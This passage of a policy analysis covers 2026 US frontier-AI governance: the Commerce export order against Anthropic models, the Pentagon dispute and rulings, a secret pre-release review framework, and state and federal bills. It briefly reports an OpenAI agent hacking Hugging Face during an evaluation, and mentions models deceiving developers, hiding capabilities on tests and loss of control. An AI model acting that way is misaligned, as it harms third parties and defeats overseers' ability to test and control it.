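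Commerce had a reasonable defence of its speed. If a jailbreak had put a powerful cyber weapon on public sale, a month of hearings would have been too slow, and a department spokesman noted that officials had resolved the matter in two weeks. The NRC can also close a nuclear plant at once, but the plant operates under a licence whose conditions the owner knows in advance. Rasser proposes a similar arrangement for AI. An independent agency would check an alleged danger within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published its reasons within 30 days. The agency could also choose a remedy that fitted the problem. For a narrow jailbreak, he suggests a fix and closer monitoring.

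Rasser's harshest criticism concerns the source of the complaint. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells its own AI models. It took its finding privately to a cabinet secretary, and no independent body checked the finding in public before the government acted on it. Rasser answers the common objection that industry could capture an AI regulator by arguing that outcomes in June already depended on which chief executive could reach which official by telephone.

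### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Many people suspected a different motive because another part of the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had never anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also argued this publicly in an essay and an interview.

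On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to comply. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a finding that a supplier might sabotage or compromise national-security systems, or he might instead use a Korean War-era law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth applied the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

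Anthropic challenged this in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Officials had conceded that Anthropic cannot access Claude once it is running in a national-security system, and that Claude is no riskier than any comparable model. Their only remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and gone beyond what the statute allowed.

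A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, upholding the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the 2022 textile opinion, found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed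 three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The judges disagreed largely over how far to defer to the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) defends deference on practical grounds, arguing that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor should be unable to use Claude for its own accounting.

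### Was the June order retaliation?

The evidence that the export order continued this quarrel is circumstantial but not trivial. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Another senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no public explanation of why the order singled out Anthropic. In August a judge found that part of the administration had retaliated against Anthropic less than four months before the June letter.

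There is also evidence that the order was not revenge. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if its investment in Anthropic suffered. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, sent the letter, and withdrew it once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. An official seeking revenge would be unlikely to have approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 institutions within two weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but by Sacks's account it had received a request first.

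The June order may have been retaliation, but the evidence does not establish that, and a genuine security concern explains most of what happened. Suspicion persists partly because no court required Commerce to produce its file on the order. In the Pentagon case, the government had to give the judge its file, which counted against it because it contained so little. If Commerce officials had good evidence, a similar review could have cleared them.

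### Which models a letter can stop

The government showed that it could cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a frontier model in one evening. The order worked because Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls and chose to obey. The same week, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence, and days later another Chinese developer, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2. Lutnick could not have cut off access to either model. The order also left Anthropic's American staff free to use both of the restricted models inside the company and to train their successors, so it did not address the risks that arise before release.

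European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington, and some allied defenders lost a tool they had been using. Rasser expects each unexplained interruption to push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. No figures yet show that the June shutdown had this effect, but foreign customers choosing a model in July had good reason to take the shutdown into account.

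Anthropic did not argue against giving the government the power to block a model. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should have that power when independent assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise concludes that Congress should write the standard and the procedure.

The administration preferred to keep its discretion. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed any licensing. At the July hearing, Democrat Ami Bera asked what would make the next company join the reviews. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the distribution of a company's model if it did not take part.

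## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before outsiders use them. Two months later, officials finished seven pages of detailed rules for these reviews, but the administration has refused to publish any of the rules.

### What the order asks for

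The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work and had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department.

One task was to create a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. The order does not mention other dangers, such as help with making biological weapons.

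The other task was a voluntary framework for developers, with three steps:

1. A company asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
2. If so, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
3. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

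The 30-day review period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although people often describe it as ending at public release. The order does not specify how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

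The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. It does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming during the 30 days, sets no standard for asking a company to wait, and creates no right enforceable in court. On paper, a company could hear the government's concerns and still release the model the next day.

The NSA also has its own interests, as it did with encryption. A model that finds unknown software flaws would help it break into foreign networks as well as defend American ones. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but those limits are part of the unpublished framework. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the NSA must tell software makers about the flaws it finds or may keep them for itself.

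### What has come out, and how

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and reportedly sent back joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. Many people had expected to read the framework because the order makes only the tests and the threshold secret. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official told reporters that the White House did not have to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

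Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from Axios, whose sources were briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, summarises their account. The framework covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, but apparently defines neither "closed" nor "advanced" clearly. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's employees face restrictions on using it. If so, the framework briefly limits a company's internal use of a model, unlike the June export order, which did not restrict use by Anthropic's American staff.

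The framework exempts open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release matters more for these models than for a model on a company's own servers. In an article that Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to the court, Mark MacCarthy argues that the framework should cover them. Officials may have wanted to avoid slowing American open-weight developers, who compete with Chinese ones, but the public can't check their reasons because the framework is unpublished.

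Members of both parties have asked for more openness. In June the Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its findings. The first of these reports appeared on 9 June, before the order against Anthropic. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked which agencies would decide whether a model was a national-security risk. They asked for a public answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

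On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants. The Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them unlawfully, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Later that month the White House science office released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

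The two sides then reached an agreement and Protect Democracy narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the documents that remained. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld:

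- The framework itself, dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May. The government offered this as the record that covers the legal authority for the scheme.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, from 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

According to the dates of the messages, officials were approving a company's customers by name five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so.

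In its letter, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But the exemption it cites applies only to properly classified records, and in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The claim may still be lawful, because officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, though under stricter conditions. The government also says it cannot release even part of any record, which is hard to believe of the framework because the order has already made the 30-day limit public. As of early December, no court was known to have ruled on these claims.

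Congress is better placed than most requesters to get the framework, because it could demand to see the document before renewing a law that the government also cites for withholding it. The 2015 law covers sharing information about cyber threats and shields companies from liability when they share it. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration launched in July, depends on that protection. As of September, Congress had been renewing the law only for short periods. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that legislators should know how GOLD EAGLE works before they renew the law again.

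### Is it a licence in practice?

Two think tanks that seldom agree both say the order amounts to licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues this at more length. Ten days after promising no licences, the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch.

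OpenAI asked for permission, waited and received it, much as it would have under a licensing rule. It had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit by warning that the Commerce Department had tools to use against companies that stayed out.

The evidence is still thin, consisting of two cases in one month, both from before the framework existed. No company is known to have refused a review since then. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Government testers may find flaws that the company missed, and the company can point to the review if something later goes wrong. Developers of open models appear to need no permission. The description "de facto licence" therefore seems accurate only for the few American companies that develop the most capable closed models.

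Before the Anthropic order, it was reasonable to expect judges to prevent this. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute and that courts would quickly block any attempt. That is probably true of a written requirement, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge and may need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

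Courts have sometimes found coercion in arrangements described as voluntary. In 1963 the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island scheme in which a state commission "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributor had complied, but the publishers sued. A customer denied access to an AI model might bring a similar case, though no court has settled whether a model is speech, as books plainly are.

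An actual licence would in some ways treat companies better, because they could appeal against a refusal, as nuclear operators can. OpenAI's approval gave it no such right, and officials could have withdrawn it a week later. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that it may have been right to do so in June. But it worries about favouritism, noting that under secret rules the president could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the public would have no way of finding out.

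### What needs to be secret

There is a good case for keeping some of the review secret. A test of hacking ability may use real flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and publishing them would help criminals at once. Published test questions also lose their value, because a developer can train a model on the answers. And a foreign intelligence service could learn from the tests which kinds of attack the NSA fears most. These arguments apply to some parts of the review much better than to others:

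| Part of the review | What an attacker or a rival could do with it | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and their answers | Train a model to pass, or to hide what it can do | Strong |
| Flaws a model has found | Break into real systems | Strong until someone repairs them |
| The exact threshold | Build a model that scores just below it | Moderate |
| Names of trusted partners | Choose a target from which to steal the model | Moderate until release |
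| Which kinds of model the review covers | Very little | Weak |
| Deadlines, and who decides | Nothing useful | None |
| Grounds for delaying a release | Little, if the rules state them in general terms | Weak |
| How to appeal | Nothing useful | None |

Keeping the threshold secret is supposed to stop developers from aiming just below it, but the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, who are best placed to do that. Withholding the number from everyone else does little to prevent it. Officials could at least publish a description in words, for example that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended network without human help.

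Whether to publish the names of the trusted partners is also a close decision. The government says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists, and thieves could use a published list to learn which hospitals or banks hold an unreleased model. But once the model is on general sale, that danger has mostly passed, and publishing the names would show whether officials had favoured anyone.

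The president's order drew roughly this line by making only the tests and the threshold secret. Protect Democracy says it is asking for neither. CAISI had also shown that a government can publish results without giving away its tests. Until this spring, it published comparisons of Chinese and American models, including security weaknesses it found in DeepSeek's. Those were easier to publish than results for an unreleased American model would be, because anyone could already download the Chinese models and test them. A short summary after release would carry less risk than a full report beforehand.

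Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump in September to publish the framework. They accepted that he might need to withhold parts of it. In a separate statement, Americans for Responsible Innovation compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. The rules that banks must follow are public, although bank examiners keep their findings about a particular bank confidential.

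### An advantage for those who have read it

The coalition also warned that secret rules would entrench the largest companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. Stan (2026) drew the same conclusion in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, based on who attended the briefings.

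A 60-person start-up building a closed model to find software flaws would need to know whether the framework will cover the model, because a month's delay could use up much of its remaining money and a secure site for the review may cost more than it can afford. OpenAI can plan for both because it has read the rules and helped edit them. Regulators often ask an industry for comments, but others can normally read and answer them. Here three competitors edited a draft together and the public saw neither their edits nor the result, which is how regulatory capture might begin.

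The big companies, however, carry most of the burden of the reviews, and a small developer that publishes its weights escapes them. The secrecy probably does more harm among customers than among developers. If a security firm gets a model weeks before its rivals, it can find and fix flaws in its clients' systems first, and a rival that is not a trusted partner does not know how to become one.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

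The Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the atomic scientists' lobby of 1945, has made some of the most specific proposals for fixing the framework. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes two changes.

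The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models independently. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

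Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would help at once, since the excluded security firm could see what it lacked. The outside assessors would help less than they seem to. They are independent of the companies but not of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. They could tell the NSA that it had misread a test, but they would be less likely to say so in public.

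Neither change would give a company a way to appeal. Under the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, authors could at least appeal to a five-person panel. A similar panel with security clearances could, within days, hear a company's objection to a delay and publish its conclusion without the test details.

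## Laws and bills that would give a public body power over frontier AI

The Trump administration reviews new models under a framework that it will not publish, while California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but by early December 2026 its members and one AI company had written at least six proposals. The mildest rely mainly on published safety plans, and the harshest would imprison people for developing advanced AI without a permit.

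### Three laws on the books

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had first proposed a stronger bill that would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow their advice, as his office explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

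The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The public cannot request these incident reports and summaries. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than two hours' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion.

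New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have forbidden some dangerous releases, but the amendments removed that ban, so New York, like California, cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

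The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power over frontier AI within the EU market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Most of this information goes to the Commission, not the public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

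The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it can cover models that the American one does not. If Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Kaplan wrote, California's duties to publish model reports do not apply to those models.

As far as is publicly known, no regulator has penalised a developer under any of the three laws. New York's law has not taken effect, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months. California has had the most time to enforce its law, and has had at least one complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and did not require the safeguards in that case. The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, which holds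 a company to promises the company writes itself and works less well when those promises are vague.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer counts only outside a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July injured nobody, and OpenAI said the agent had been taking part in an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI therefore arguably had no duty to report the hack to California.

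### How Congress came to have so many proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they introduced its central part, on frontier models, as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an outside commentary, points out that this is fast for Congress. The bill had three sponsors from each party.

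Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, days after the news about Hugging Face. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

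| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides | Strongest power | When they could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Commerce Secretary | Emergency order restricting a model | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusing to approve a release | Before release |
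| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models, including those used only inside a company | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Blocking a release, limiting how fast capabilities grow | Unacceptable danger |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | A court, at the government's request | Blocking a model | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The most powerful models, as CISA defines them | Department of Homeland Security | Ordering a shutdown | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |
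| Ban Superintelligence Act | "Advanced" AI, as a new secretary defines it | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Refusing a permit to work on it | Before the work begins |

The FRONTIER Act builds on what *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, calls an emerging consensus that companies should write and publish safety frameworks. The July text classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. According to *HR9925*, an entry in PolicyRisk's bill tracker, a "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years, and a "very large" one has had $5 billion in revenue and spent $10 billion. The June draft used only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, according to ArcaMax. Counting spending as well brings in a laboratory that trains powerful models but sells very little.

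The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework, undergo an annual audit, and publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model, according to a summary on BillTrack50. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a government-licensed private firm, to assess them continuously. State attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The public would see the frameworks and release reports but not the verifiers' assessments, which the bill exempts from the Freedom of Information Act.

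The Commerce Secretary's emergency power comes with more safeguards than the June export order had. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer can seek a fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there. Congress receives every order, plus a report twice a year on how the department has used the power. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations are crimes.

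According to that summary, this procedure would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule would have changed the events of June, because a private letter about a jailbreak would not have been enough. An official might still get around it by citing other grounds, as Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence rather than catastrophe.

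The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Roll Call reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order to use it. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies, so the requirement could amount to a ban on releasing open models unless CISA exempted them.

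The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, is the only one of the six based on requiring permission to do the work at all. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes its terms. Companies would give the new department complete access to their computers and buildings, and the secretary could keep adjusting the definition of "advanced" AI. The worst offenders could spend 20 years in prison, and employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. Those powers resemble the Atomic Energy Commission's in 1946, except that the companies would still own what they built.

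These bills offer little to people who are not officials, developers or auditors. The July FRONTIER text would give the developer a hearing on an emergency order, but would give no similar right to a hospital that relied on the model or feared it. The Commerce Department would normally have to take public comments on the rules it wrote, which is more than Congress requires for export controls. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a hospital could sue, but only after a model had attacked it.

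### After the November elections

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Members of the new majority disagree on how far to go. Wilkins quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI development "on day one". Wilkins also doubts whether moderate Democrats will support the Ban Superintelligence Act. Senator Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and would normally become its chair. In October, she set out six principles for AI legislation in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier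 AI* (2026).

President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, so each of these bills needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override him. In early December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three main bills with sponsors from both parties, and it had one Republican sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) adds that Trahan was still talking to Obernolte.

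The more promising sign for a compromise is that Republican leaders were already negotiating. In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill with a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. They had published no text, and Cruz had already cancelled one committee session on AI legislation.

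### One disputed model under three bills

Suppose the company whose model finds flaws in hospital software is ready to release it. The company is "very large" and used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train the model, so all three bills below apply. Its own testers never got the model to write working attack code. An outside tester reworded the requests and succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts. The company answers that the flaws involved were already public and that older models can exploit them too. The success rate in the test was 2%, but with so few successes the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%.

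**Under the July FRONTIER Act**, the company could publish its report and release the model on schedule. Its verifier would assess whether the safeguards were good enough. If the outside tester's findings alarmed the Commerce Secretary, he could issue an emergency order, but he would have to justify it at a hearing as a response to an imminent catastrophic risk. Working exploits for publicly known flaws would probably not meet that standard, so the model would stay on sale unless someone found something worse.

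Under the MONITOR Act, a company could not release a frontier model until the regulator approved it, using evidence from an independent verifier. An official who was unsure could ask for more tests, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime. The company, rather than the government, would therefore bear the consequences of doubt, as would hospitals that wanted to use the model to repair their systems.

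**Under the SAFE AI Act**, the disagreement would come up earlier. Government evaluators working inside the company would test the model before its staff began using it. They could repeat the outsider's test 2,000 times, and if they succeeded 40 times, the range for the success rate would narrow to between about 1.4% and 2.7%. The Commerce Secretary could then block the release if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous, without waiting for an imminent catastrophe. But most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the ordinary testing rules would start in September 2028, and only the emergency power would be available until then.

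More testing would show how often the model helps an attacker, but not whether 2% is too often or whether help with a known flaw matters. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary and then a judge would have to answer those questions in a hurry. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would answer them in advance by writing standards, which is better, provided the standards are ready before the first hard case.

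### Approval beforehand or power to intervene afterwards

Supporters of checks before release think the company should bear the burden of proof. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said that developers ought to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Hashim and colleagues argue that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That is a point in the bill's favour, because OpenAI waited for permission in June without any published standard or right of appeal.

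Opponents say officials cannot write good rules for something that changes so quickly. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work. He wants verifiers to compete and to answer for real-world results. This objection applies more to detailed rules than to approval itself, because a regulator could approve each model on its own evidence.

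The practical objection is stronger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass federal tests before release can only be as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. If CAISI cannot keep up, it has to approve models without adequate testing or delay them all.

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for models with openly published weights, because weights cannot be recalled once they are out, whereas a chatbot can be shut down by a later order. Congress could require approval for open releases of the most capable models and rely on emergency powers for other models. That would put the heaviest burden on open-weight developers, which are often smaller, and would not affect weights published abroad.

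Neither approach covers a model that a company keeps for its own use unless the law says so. Hashim and colleagues prefer the SAFE AI Act to the other two bills partly because it would cover such models. It would also let CAISI require companies to keep a set level of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This is the most ambitious power in the three main bills and the hardest to define in law, because there is no agreed unit for measuring growth in capability. If an official set a limit on test scores, for example, a company's models might still improve in ways the tests don't measure.

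### Who would do the testing, and for whom

The three main bills would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Congress would not have to build an agency from nothing, because CAISI is already there and has tested frontier models. But the department's job is also to promote American business, and it ran the chip controls while the president was trading them for revenue. An independent agency of the kind Rasser proposes would at least have no exports to promote, even if the president could dismiss its head at will.

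The Ban Superintelligence Act would create a separate department led by a cabinet secretary. The department would have no industry to promote, but it would be no more independent of the president than the Commerce Department is.

Senators negotiating in September disagreed most about who should run the tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that placing "truly independent monitors" inside the companies was one of the most promising ideas. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government do its own testing.

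Private verifiers can pay staff more than the government does and hire faster, but if companies choose and pay the verifiers, they have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the ratings were far too generous. A government licence helps only if the government is willing to revoke it. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that private verification means creating a whole industry to check about five companies, and thinks that government testers might be faster and more independent. With so few companies, that seems right. But government testers may not be independent of the president, and a company that has quarrelled with the Pentagon would have reason to prefer a private firm.

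### Federal and state authority

When Congress regulates something, it can set a floor and let states add stronger rules, or it can *preempt* (override) state laws. Technology companies and the Trump administration have mostly wanted preemption. They argue that a model is a single product sold everywhere, so a developer facing 50 different laws would spend its effort on paperwork or follow whichever state was strictest. In the latter case, they say, California would in effect regulate for Texas, whose voters have no say in California's laws.

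In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Great American AI Act then proposed a compromise, a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

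Safety groups disliked the compromise, though they liked much of the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but wrote that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. He thought the states had already done far more to protect children and consumers.

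The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to new state duties on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. By December the three main bills would no longer override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Jacobs describes her bill as "a floor – not a ceiling". In September, the Senate negotiators' draft would still have overridden state laws, as would parts of Anthropic's draft. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

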